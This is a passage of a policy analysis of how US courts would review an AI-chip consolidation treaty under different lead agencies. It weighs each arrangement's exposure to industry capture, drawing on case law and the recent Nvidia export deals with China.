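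Second, Congress can expressly tell an agency to define a term. One of the Supreme Court's examples is a law that makes companies report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) any defect that could create "a substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations which the Commission shall promulgate". With wording like that, a judge asks whether the definition stays within the limits Congress set and whether the agency reasoned sensibly, not whether some other definition would have been better.

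A chip law could copy this almost word for word. It might cover any cluster of connected AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents, "as defined by regulations which the agency shall issue", and let the agency move the threshold between, for example, 8 and 32. The agency could then quickly decide whether the law covers a cluster at exactly 16, which MIRI's draft leaves unclear. Without the clause, the cluster's owner could ask a judge to decide. The upper and lower limits would also help defend the law against the argument that Congress had given away its own power to make law. The Supreme Court rarely accepts that argument and rejected it again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

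Congress would need to name an American agency in that clause, because an American court might not enforce an emergency change to the threshold made by the director of the treaty's technical body. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, held that decisions the parties to the ozone treaty had made after the United States joined were not law that American courts could enforce. The chip agency would therefore need the power to adopt the director's changes as its own rules, on the same day if necessary.

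How much all this protects an agency is still somewhat uncertain. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson 2026) lists questions that *Loper Bright* left open, including how much weight an agency's reading deserves and how courts should police delegations. Even Mulvey, one of the lawyers for the fishing companies that won the case, did not think the decision had settled everything.

### Why it matters which agency decides

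In January 1999 two ships collided in the Miami Harbor channel. Under a treaty rule, anyone "in doubt" whether another ship is doing enough to avoid a collision must sound five whistle blasts. The Coast Guard suspended the licence of Captain John Nitkin, the pilot of one ship, for not sounding them. The National Transportation Safety Board reversed the suspension, reasoning that Nitkin had been certain the other ship was doing the wrong thing and so was not in doubt. In *Collins v. National Transportation Safety Board* (2003), the D.C. Circuit had to decide which agency's reading of the rule should prevail.

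The judges chose the Coast Guard's reading, following *Martin v. OSHRC* (1991). In *Martin*, the Secretary of Labor wrote and enforced workplace-safety rules while a separate commission heard the cases. The Supreme Court held that courts should defer to the Secretary's reasonable reading of the rules, because Congress wanted one official to be accountable for the whole policy.

*Martin* concerned an agency's reading of its own regulations, not of a statute. The Supreme Court narrowed that kind of deference in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) but did not abolish it in *Loper Bright*. Before deferring, a judge must find that the regulation is genuinely ambiguous and that the agency's reading draws on its expertise. If one body wrote the chip rules and another heard the cases, the rule-writer's reading of an unclear technical term would probably still prevail.

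In *Collins*, the D.C. Circuit also distinguished three ways for agencies to share a law:

- Dozens of agencies apply the same general law, such as the Freedom of Information Act. None of them gets deference.
- Several specialised agencies can regulate the same company, as with federal bank deposit insurance. Deference is doubtful, because the company could get conflicting orders.
- Each agency has its own separate group of people to regulate. *Chevron* deference was possible here.

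The whistle rule was closest to the last arrangement. The Coast Guard enforced it against pilots on American ships, the Navy against its own officers, and the states against pilots on foreign ships. The judges still settled for Skidmore weight, because "five whistle blasts should mean the same thing" to everyone in the channel. They warned that if the three enforcers read the rule differently, each reading would be much less persuasive.

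The parts of *Collins* about *Chevron* are obsolete, but its warning about conflicting readings matters more now that agencies must rely mostly on persuading courts. Dividing authority over chips by owner, as the United States does for chemical plants, would create a situation much like that of the whistle rule, because Energy would apply the word "connected" to its laboratories and Commerce would apply it to companies. If their definitions differed, a judge would have good reason to discount both, particularly when servers had moved from one department's sites to the other's. The two departments could avoid this by issuing one joint regulation.

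An agency can also lose by ruling on something it doesn't understand. In 2001 Attorney General John Ashcroft declared that doctors who prescribed lethal drugs under Oregon's assisted-suicide law were violating federal drug law. The Supreme Court rejected his reading 6–3 in *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006). Congress had left medical judgments under the drug law largely to the health secretary, and Ashcroft had no medical expertise and had apparently consulted nobody outside the Justice Department. *Loper Bright* doesn't weaken this decision, because the justices had refused to defer to Ashcroft, and their reasoning about expertise fits Skidmore weight well.

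A State Department ruling that the 25-gigabit limit covers a new kind of optical link would have the same weakness. Courts would probably give more weight to the same ruling from Commerce's engineers. If State led the programme, it would be wise to document its consultations with engineers or, better, to let another agency sign the technical rules.

### Technical findings

*Loper Bright* did not change how courts review an agency's factual findings and policy choices. Under the APA, a judge can overturn a policy choice if it is "arbitrary, capricious, [or] an abuse of discretion", which is hard to show when the agency has explained its decision.

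*Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983) is the classic example of courts deferring to an agency. When the NRC licensed reactors, it assumed that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radioactivity into the environment. Environmentalists called this far too optimistic. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption without dissent because the commission had admitted the uncertainty and explained why it thought the assumption was reasonable overall. The justices held that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes scientific predictions within its special expertise.

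The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. A lower court faulted the board's environmental study for neglecting the extra drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed, again without dissent, and told judges to give agencies substantial deference on how far such studies should reach. But the environmental law in that case only requires an agency to study the consequences of a decision, and judges may defer less to an order that takes away someone's servers.

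A chip agency would have to defend its use of tools like Kimpson's power monitor, which occasionally raises false alarms. The agency would have a strong case if it disclosed the false-alarm rate and required a second kind of evidence before freezing anything, but it would probably lose if it ignored the false alarms, however expert its staff.

The agency also has to record its explanation before the lawsuit, because courts normally refuse to consider reasons that an agency's lawyers think of afterwards. This would be difficult in the first 120 days, when inspectors would have little time for paperwork. A short standard form for each decision, with the laboratory's report attached, would probably be enough in most cases.

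### Security, treaties and emergencies

Judges usually defer to the executive branch on foreign policy and defence. They also give "great weight" to the views of agencies that enforce a treaty, as the D.C. Circuit noted in the whistle case. The State Department would normally present the government's interpretation of a chip treaty. But MIRI's draft treaty would need an act of Congress before officials could take chips from private owners, so judges would mostly be interpreting that act. Two Supreme Court decisions show how the government can lose such a case even when it relies on a treaty or an emergency.

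The first case arose from the chemical weapons treaty. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had gotten her friend pregnant. She spread irritating chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob, and the friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the act that implements the treaty. The act covers almost any toxic chemical used to cause harm.

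All nine justices sided with Bond in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Six reasoned that Congress would have been much clearer if it had wanted the chemical weapons law to cover local assaults, which the states normally prosecute. Courts don't defer to prosecutors about the meaning of criminal laws, so the case is a weaker guide to civil orders. But a chip law that simply copied the treaty's definitions could raise the same doubt, since a judge might not believe Congress meant to cover chips in a hobbyist's garage. Congress could prevent this by stating that the law covers small private clusters and explaining why they matter.

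The second decision is the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The act lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency. The justices held, six to three, that this power does not include imposing tariffs.

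The six disagreed about the reasons. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a court expects clear permission from Congress before it accepts that the executive has a power of vast economic and political importance. They rejected an exception for emergencies and, at least for tariffs, one for foreign affairs. The other three in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the act was enough to decide the case. The three dissenters would have made an exception for foreign affairs. No majority has therefore decided whether the doctrine applies to a security measure like chip consolidation. Tariffs are also an unusual case, because the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress alone.

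A chip programme would be big enough to trigger the doctrine. In 2021 the Supreme Court blocked a pandemic ban on evictions with an estimated impact of nearly $50 billion, enough to buy about 1.6 million H100s at 2025 prices. A government would be safest with a statute that plainly authorises officials to register, move and hold chips.

The 1977 act would be a poor substitute because it covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. It could probably reach a Chinese company's servers in Virginia, but not a state university's. For the property it does cover, the act lets a president regulate or prohibit actions including "holding", "use", "transfer" and "transportation", powers that seem well suited to controlling chips.

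### What an agency brings from its own statute

Commerce has unusual legal protection. The U.S. Code exempts its export control functions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the requirements for public comment on new rules and the provisions for ordinary court review.

A textile company tested this protection after Commerce blacklisted its Xinjiang spinning mill in 2020 for using forced labour. The company denied the finding and argued that the law's blacklist provision mentions weapons, terrorism and similar threats, but not human rights. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing.

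Because of the exemption, the company could seek only a narrow kind of review, known as ultra vires review. It had to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers and broken a clear and mandatory prohibition. An ordinary legal error would not have been enough. The judges, quoting an earlier case, called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", and they gave Commerce additional deference because the case concerned foreign policy.

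That decision predates *Loper Bright*, but the narrow review should survive because it comes from the exemption, not from *Chevron*. The Supreme Court repeated the football comparison in *NRC v. Texas* (2025), when it rejected a challenge to a nuclear waste site. Moloney (2025) is more worried, because BIS justifies its listings with broad terms such as "national security", and also criticises the listings for long delays and a lack of transparency.

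Most of a chip treaty would fall outside the exemption from ordinary review. The exemption applies only to powers under the export-control part of the law, which the D.C. Circuit (2022) described in a case brought by FedEx. That part covers exports, re-exports and "in-country transfers". An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a foreign country, so a delivery from California to Ohio would not count. An order blocking a shipment of chips to Malaysia would still be exempt, but an order requiring an Ohio university to register its servers would go through ordinary review, even if the same BIS officials signed it.

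The existing exemption is a weak reason to choose Commerce, because Congress could put the chip law in the same subchapter or write a similar exemption for another agency. Congress might also hesitate to exempt the chip law, because the people losing access to the courts would be American owners who had done nothing wrong. Even with an exemption, owners would keep some claims. Since *Webster v. Doe* (1988), courts have required very clear wording before they accept that Congress has barred constitutional claims. Judges also decide for themselves how much compensation is just.

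A middle course would be to send all challenges straight to one appeals court, with 30 days to file and no automatic halt to the programme while a case is pending. Many NRC orders already go directly to an appeals court. Any agency could also try to issue its rules without public comment, using the APA's exceptions for military and foreign affairs functions or for urgent cases.

The other candidates' legal advantages don't transfer easily to AI chips either. In 1968 the D.C. Circuit called the Atomic Energy Act "virtually unique" in how much it leaves to the agency in charge, but that discretion applies to nuclear energy. Courts defer heavily to military judgment, as in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), which let the Navy train with sonar despite the risk to whales. The Defense Department could expect similar deference on how to guard a data centre, but not on whether a gaming card is an AI chip.

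### Fines and juries

Export-control fines are large enough to matter to a chip owner. Under the U.S. Code, Commerce can fine an exporter up to $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A similar rule for hidden chips would allow a fine of up to $1 million for hiding a $500,000 cluster. But Commerce imposes these fines itself, after a hearing inside the executive branch, and recent court decisions have made that procedure risky.

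In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its own judges to fine people for fraud, because the Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in the kinds of cases that courts of law traditionally heard. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the most important factor was the remedy, since a civil penalty is meant to punish. An exception for "public rights" covers several historic categories, including immigration, tax collection and foreign commerce.

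The foreign commerce category may well protect Commerce's export fines, but it is much less likely to protect a fine for hiding servers in Ohio. The agency could argue that failing to register a computer, unlike fraud, doesn't resemble any traditional lawsuit, but the justices have warned lower courts to treat the exception with care. A copy of the chemical weapons procedure, in which State and Commerce share an in-house case, would be open to the same challenge.

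The Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026) offers a way around the problem. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million over their handling of customers' location data. Both companies paid, then argued that they had been entitled to a jury. The Court ruled against them 8–1 because the orders did not bind them. A company can refuse to pay, and the Justice Department then has five years to sue and must prove the whole case again to a jury. Until a court orders payment, no interest builds up and the FCC can't hold the unpaid order against the company.

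Congress could copy this design for chips. The Congressional Research Service also describes a design in which the accused chooses between a hearing at the agency and a trial in court. Both designs could leave many cases to the Justice Department, which might decline to sue. Congress can avoid that by letting the agency's own lawyers sue. An agency that expected to disagree with the Justice Department about priorities would want this power from the start.

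If the owner fought a fine, none of these procedures would make it binding in time to affect a 120-day deadline, so the agency would have to rely on freezing the hardware. *Jarkesy* shouldn't prevent a temporary freeze, because a freeze is much closer to an injunction, which judges have traditionally ordered without a jury, than to a penalty. The owner would still be entitled to a prompt hearing. If the agency wanted to keep the chips permanently as a punishment, it should expect a jury trial.

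### One disputed chip under three structures

Imagine a film studio in California that owns 50 Nvidia RTX 4090s, which are gaming cards, and keeps them in one room to render special effects. Each has a total processing performance of about 5,285:

50 × 5,285 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 16.7 H100-equivalents

Together the cards have 1,200 gigabytes of memory, below the separate limit of 1,280. They exceed the computing threshold, but only if a gaming card counts as an AI chip. Suppose the law covers processors "suited to" training or running AI models and doesn't define the phrase. The studio argues that the phrase means chips designed for AI. The government argues that it means any chip capable of the work, and orders the studio to give up the cards.

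Under any structure, courts would probably uphold the government's technical finding that the 50 cards could train a model together, if engineers had tested similar cards and written up the results. Courts would also respect its judgment that exempting gaming cards would upset China, although that judgment can't extend the statute beyond its wording. The structures differ in how much courts would defer to the government's reading of the statute.

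| Who decides | Strongest point in court | Weakest point in court |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce alone | A record on this card going back to 2023 | That record is about exports |
| State and Commerce jointly | Knowledge of both the treaty and the chips | Any sign that they disagree |
| A new authority | One definition, issued soon after the law | No record of its own |

If Commerce decided alone, it could point out that it has restricted sales of this card to China since 2023. Under Skidmore, courts give weight to expert, consistent positions like this one. The studio would reply that export rules have a different purpose and treat gaming cards more leniently than data-centre chips. Commerce would probably win, but a judge could reasonably rule against it. The export-control shield wouldn't help Commerce, because the cards never left California.

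A court might defer even more to State and Commerce together if they had signed one regulation, since State knows what the negotiators meant and Commerce knows the hardware. It could defer much less if the two had contradicted each other. If State had told the treaty's technical body that gaming cards count, while Commerce's help desk had told the studio that they don't, the studio's lawyers would show the judge both letters. A joint position issued after the lawsuit began would do little to restore the court's deference.

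A new authority would have nobody to contradict its definition. Courts favor definitions adopted soon after Congress passes a law, as this one would be, but the authority would have no earlier decisions to cite. It could adopt BIS's files on the card if it explained in its own words why they applied to a domestic rule. Consistency might become a problem later. If the president can dismiss the authority's head at will, the issue in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a new president could install someone with a different definition, and the next judge would give the authority's interpretation less weight.

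The differences shrink considerably if Congress adds that "suited to" has the meaning the agency gives it by regulation. The studio would then have to show that the definition went beyond what the phrase could cover, or that the agency's reasons made no sense. Commerce or a new authority could expect to win that case, and so could State and Commerce if the clause gave the power to only one of them. If both could define the phrase, the studio could still argue about whose definition applied.

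## Which arrangement is most exposed to capture by industry?

Chip owners can sue an agency that goes too far, but it is much harder to sue one that does too little. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), American courts presume that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. If the lead agency let a cloud company leave half a data centre off its declaration, a court might never review that decision.

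Commerce is probably the agency most exposed to industry pressure. It has a legal duty to promote American business, and Nvidia has had unusually good access to its leaders. Energy and Defense have less reason to please chip sellers, but they use many AI chips themselves and might exempt their own from consolidation.

### How to tell capture from influence

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, through the industry's intent and action. Anyone alleging capture should first give an account of the public interest that could be proved wrong. They should then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry deliberately did enough to have plausibly caused much of the shift. Showing that companies gained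 isn't enough, since they may gain by luck or from a sensible rule.

Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose capture far too often. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to try to abolish the commission that regulated railways. Olney expected the commission to adopt "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. The letter only records a prediction by one man with a stake in the outcome, but scholars have quoted it as evidence of capture ever since.

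The American case that comes closest to Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to start a scheduled domestic airline and granted none. Fares on routes within California, which the board didn't control, were often about half those on similar routes elsewhere. Even in this case, Carpenter and Moss question how well anyone has proved that the airlines caused the policy.

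They also distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, from strong capture, where it would be better to scrap or replace the regulator. They suspect weak capture is common. A country can tolerate it in most fields, but a chip treaty might not survive it. If American officials overlooked 5 per cent of the country's chips as a favour to their owners, the programme would still cover the other 95 per cent, but China might leave the agreement.

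### Promotion and fees

Under its governing statute, Commerce must "foster, promote, and develop" American commerce. Under an executive order from July 2025, it also runs a programme to sell packages of American AI technology, including chips, abroad. The following month, the government took a stake of almost 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel through Commerce. Officials outside BIS do the selling, but they and the head of BIS report to the same secretary.

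The best-known warning about mixing these jobs is the Minerals Management Service, an Interior Department bureau that leased offshore oil fields, collected more than $10 billion in a typical year and inspected rigs for safety. In 2008 Interior's inspector general found that about a third of the staff in one royalty programme had accepted gifts from oil companies, two of them at least 135 times. A 2010 report described an inspector who visited a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with the company, and recorded no violations. Interior began splitting the bureau into three in May 2010, a month after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers.

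The gifts were plainly improper, but they don't prove that oil companies wrote the safety policy. Christopher Carrigan, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, argues that the bureau put production and revenue first because elected politicians wanted it to. If he is right, the promotional duty looks, if anything, more dangerous, because a bureau could neglect safety without anyone bribing it.

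Among the existing agencies, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the most exposed to capture through fees, because by law it recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Fees do the most harm when a company can move to another regulator. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from savings banks, which could switch regulators by changing their charters. Washington Mutual supplied 12 to 15 per cent of the office's revenue. According to a Senate investigation, examiners recorded more than 500 serious problems at the bank over five years but didn't force it to fix its lending. Its failure in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress abolished the regulator two years later.

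A reactor owner can't leave the NRC so easily, although private developers can now start with the Energy Department. BIS is safe from this kind of pressure for now, because the export control law forbids it from charging for licence applications.

### Information and careers

An agency without enough engineers has to rely on the industry's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees approve Boeing's designs on its behalf. The FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. About 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The FAA never fully understood how much power Boeing had given a new flight-control system that contributed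 to two crashes, which killed 346 people.

State would be the most exposed to capture through reliance on industry experts if it led a chip programme, because it has almost no chip engineers. A new compute authority would be nearly as exposed until it had hired some. Either would be tempted to let cloud companies certify their own inventories. That could work if government inspectors recounted a random sample. Letting Nvidia's staff decide whether a new chip counts under the treaty would be much riskier, because few outsiders could check the answer. The Energy Department is the least dependent on the companies because its laboratories have their own experts.

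Career moves have less predictable effects. In a 2015 study, Ed deHaan and colleagues followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission through 284 accounting cases. Lawyers who later went to private firms had generally been tougher in court, perhaps because toughness showed off their skill, though lawyers based in Washington showed some signs of the opposite. In 2018, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found a more worrying pattern at the patent office. Examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and to other firms likely to hire them.

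Chip officials' work would be more like the patent examiners', with many small decisions that nobody reviews. A trial lawyer impresses future employers by winning in public, but a chip inspector could gain a company's goodwill by accepting its explanation for 40 missing chips. A new authority would probably be the most exposed, because its engineers' skills would be worth most to a handful of companies. Of the agencies whose departures to industry have been counted, Defense has the most. Congress's auditors found that 14 large contractors employed 1,718 of its former senior and procurement officials in 2019, though most of them worked for arms makers rather than chip companies.

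### The government's cut of chip sales to China

Political leaders can also acquire a financial interest in sales that their officials regulate. In August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in exchange for export licences. Digital Watch's *Nvidia and AMD to pay 15% share of China AI chip revenue* reports that Nvidia's sales of its H20 chip in China had exceeded $7 billion in one quarter before the export restrictions.

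| Date | What happened | Government's share |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The administration halts H20 sales to China | – |
| August 2025 | It agrees to license Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 | 15% |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the stronger H200 to approved buyers | 25% |
| January 2026 | Trump puts an import tariff on such chips | 25%, as a tariff |
| August 2026 | Reuters and Nvidia report the first small H200 deliveries | 25%, as a tariff |

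The 15 per cent seems never to have been paid. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that August that the government had expressed an "expectation" of the money but had published no regulation (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia also warned investors that it might face lawsuits over such a request, and stated in a filing quoted by Capital Brief that it had not yet shipped any H20s under the new licences. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, later told Congress that the company had never paid the government a fee or a share of revenue before the 25 per cent arrangement, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026).

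The government's share of Nvidia's H20 sales raised fairly obvious legal problems, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids licence fees. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, considered the share illegal (EconoTimes, *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal*, 2026).

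For the H200, the administration chose to tax the chips on their way in. Nvidia can bring them from Taiwan to the United States, pay an import tariff and then send them on to China. The tariff order of 14 January 2026 covers certain chips not intended for American use (White & Case, *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*). Importers can normally reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but this order rules that out (EY, *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors*, 2026). Industry executives told the Financial Times that the tariff was meant to collect the 25 per cent and protect the deal from legal challenge (Williams, Acton and colleagues, *US government to take 25% cut of AMD, NVIDIA AI sales*, 2026). The order doesn't mention the deal, but the chips it taxes overlap with those in BIS's new licensing policy (Cassidy Levy Kent, *Initial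 Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*).

BIS has approved far more chips than Nvidia and AMD have delivered. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) lists requests to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and approvals for more than 879,000. Some approved buyers, such as Alibaba and Tencent, are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the licence records, which run from December 2025 to May 2026, are marked "Approved, not shipped". In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026),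 partly because Beijing first blocked the imports and then let in only small numbers.

The government doesn't seem to have published a total of what it has collected, but the deliveries allow a rough estimate. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. If each chip sold for about $31,000, the 2025 price of an H100, a 25 per cent tariff on those 20,000 chips would raise $155 million. Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips are H200s, and if Nvidia delivered them all, the tariff would raise about $4.5 billion at the same price, or 19 times BIS's 2026 budget.

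BIS wouldn't keep that money, so its licensing officers have no direct stake in a sale. The president and his cabinet do gain from the revenue, and they can overrule the officers. Under a chip treaty, they would face the same temptation whenever the technical body or an American inspector wanted to stop a profitable shipment. Trump has also said he has thought about the government taking a stake in Nvidia. If it did, the lead agency would be regulating a company whose share price affected public finances.

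### Access, and the case against Commerce

Access to politicians is worth a lot of money. A 2012 study by Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost about 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much about policy as before, so clients had apparently been paying for their connection to the senator.

Nvidia's leaders have reportedly dealt directly with the president and senior officials. According to Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, chief executive Huang testified on 1 December that he had settled the government's share of those sales with Trump personally. Huang said Trump asked for 50 per cent, he offered 15 and they agreed on 25. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) cites sources who say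 that Teter, the lawyer, spoke several times a day with officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Kessler pressed his staff at the department to approve H200 sales faster.

Nvidia also gave $25 million towards Trump's new White House ballroom in October 2025, at the White House's request and two months before he allowed the H200 sales. The source is *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026), an account of Huang's testimony by Novaknown, a small outlet. The timing looks bad but doesn't show that the gift affected the decision.

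By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the case against Commerce is plausible but incomplete. Policy moved towards the industry, from a halt in April 2025 to hundreds of thousands of approvals a year later. The industry certainly sought this change, and Huang called access to China "a big gift for us". But Trump's trade talks with Beijing could also explain much of it. Evidence of intent may also be hard to find. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) counts 138 answers of "I do not recall" and says that Huang routinely deletes his messages.

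*Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) makes Commerce look worse than the White House. It cites sources who say that Trump approved new curbs three times while Lutnick held them up. If they are right, Commerce wasn't simply following the president's policy in the months before it blacklisted Megaspeed.

Whether the sales serve the public interest is the least settled part of the case. Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while critics think they strengthen the Chinese military. People can hold either view honestly, and critics of a policy often call it capture when they have only lost the argument. A chip treaty would leave less room for such disagreement. If a statute required the agency to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents by day 120, an official who let a company skip the register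 couldn't defend that as a difference of opinion about China.

Industry influence under a treaty might also make the agency too strict. The big cloud companies would be the obvious choice to host servers from small clusters, so they would have a reason to lobby for a low threshold and costly security rules that only they could meet. A regulator worried about lax enforcement could easily mistake this lobbying for sincere support for the treaty.

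### Departments that use the chips

The Energy Department, which already has El Capitan, announced another very large machine in October 2025, Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The Defense Department is also a large customer, and in July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI developers. If either department led consolidation, it would have to decide whether its own work counted as an exception. Carpenter and Moss allow that interests other than the regulated industry can capture a regulator, and here the interest would be the department's own.

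Energy's record of policing itself is poor. For decades the department and its predecessors oversaw safety and waste at their own nuclear weapons plants, often behind secrecy rules. In June 1989 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided one of them, Rocky Flats in Colorado. The contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. When Ohio tried to fine Energy over waste at another plant, the Supreme Court held in 1992 that federal law didn't let states fine the department for past violations. Within six months, Congress changed the hazardous waste law to allow such fines.

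A chip law would need a similar clause from the start, putting government clusters under the same register and inspectors as private ones. It would also have to replace the chemical weapons rule that lets an agency take charge of its own sites by notifying State. Fines between federal departments have little effect, since the money stays in the Treasury. It would be more useful to let an outside official switch off a government cluster until the department had declared it.

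A security agency might also enforce too hard. Its leaders would take the blame for a hidden cluster, while the harm from wrongly seizing a hospital's servers would fall on the hospital. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, was meant to catch economic spies, but prosecutors also charged academics over undisclosed Chinese ties, and several of those cases collapsed. They dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, a year after his arrest. Many AI researchers in the United States were born in China, so a search for hidden chips could go wrong in the same way.

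Secrecy would make such mistakes harder to discover. After a bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948, three widows sued, and the Air Force refused to give the court its accident report, saying it contained military secrets. The Supreme Court accepted this in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). When the report became public about fifty years later, it described maintenance failures and no important secrets that the families could see. A chip agency could keep its sites confidential and still publish how many clusters it had frozen and how many of those it had to give back.

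### Would a single-purpose agency be safer?

A new authority could start without a duty to promote exports, which Commerce has, or supercomputers of its own, which Energy has. But a body that regulates one industry, as the airline board did, hears mostly from that industry. The legal scholar Jonathan Macey argued in 1992 that such agencies are easier to capture than those that oversee many industries, where companies with different interests check one another. Commerce also hears from chip buyers, farmers and carmakers, though few of them care much whether a particular server is registered.

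Placing a regulator inside a broad department does not guarantee that it will avoid capture either. The minerals bureau sat inside Interior, which also runs the national parks, and the FAA is part of Transportation. Carrigan later compared government ratings of federal agencies and found that regulators with other jobs tended to score worse than those that only regulated. That supports a separate authority, though the ratings measured general management rather than capture.

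Much would depend on how Congress designed the authority. Barkow (2010), in *Insulating Agencies*, argues that lawyers pay too much attention to formal independence from the president. She is concerned about lopsided pressure, where one side of an issue has money and organisation and the other has little. She identifies five neglected design features that help to counter this imbalance, including an agency's source of funding. Chip consolidation would face very lopsided pressure, because thousands of owners would want exemptions and hardly anyone would lobby for more thorough searches.

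### Which safeguards have worked?

Removing a regulator's duty to promote its industry only partly protects it from capture. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, after a crash in Florida killed 110 people. But two decades later the FAA still depended on Boeing's engineers, so it delegated most of its certification plans for the 737 MAX. Separating promotion from regulation also takes time. The Interior Department needed more than 16 months to finish breaking up the minerals bureau.

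Protecting an agency's funding from Congress doesn't help if the agency's head declines to request the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its budget from the Federal Reserve, so companies can't lobby Congress to cut it every year. But in February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, asked the Fed for no money for the next quarter. A chip law could avoid this problem by fixing the sum and having the Treasury pay it automatically.

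The source of payment matters for private auditors too, as Esther Duflo and colleagues showed in a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked part of their work. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. If private firms count chips, the lead agency should pick and pay them in the same way.

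A long ban on later employment in the industry could drive away the engineers the agency most wants and, if the lawyers in deHaan's study were typical, might also remove a reason to work hard. Narrower rules seem better, such as the NRC's practice of moving resident inspectors to another plant after at most seven years. But somebody has to enforce them. Federal law already forbade officials to handle matters involving a company they were negotiating with for a job, and the minerals inspector made his four visits anyway.

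Inspectors general are good at finding such problems but have little power to stop them, because they can only recommend changes and the president can dismiss them. The Interior Department's inspector general exposed the gifts in the royalty programme 19 months before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, but the bureau kept its conflicting jobs. Bagley's *Agency Hygiene* proposes a body within the executive branch that would look for capture, and whose recommendations the government would have to carry out unless Congress objected. But this body would answer to the same president as the agencies it investigated. An article in ProMarket also notes that nobody has agreed on how to measure capture or who could judge it without bias, which would make any such audit difficult.

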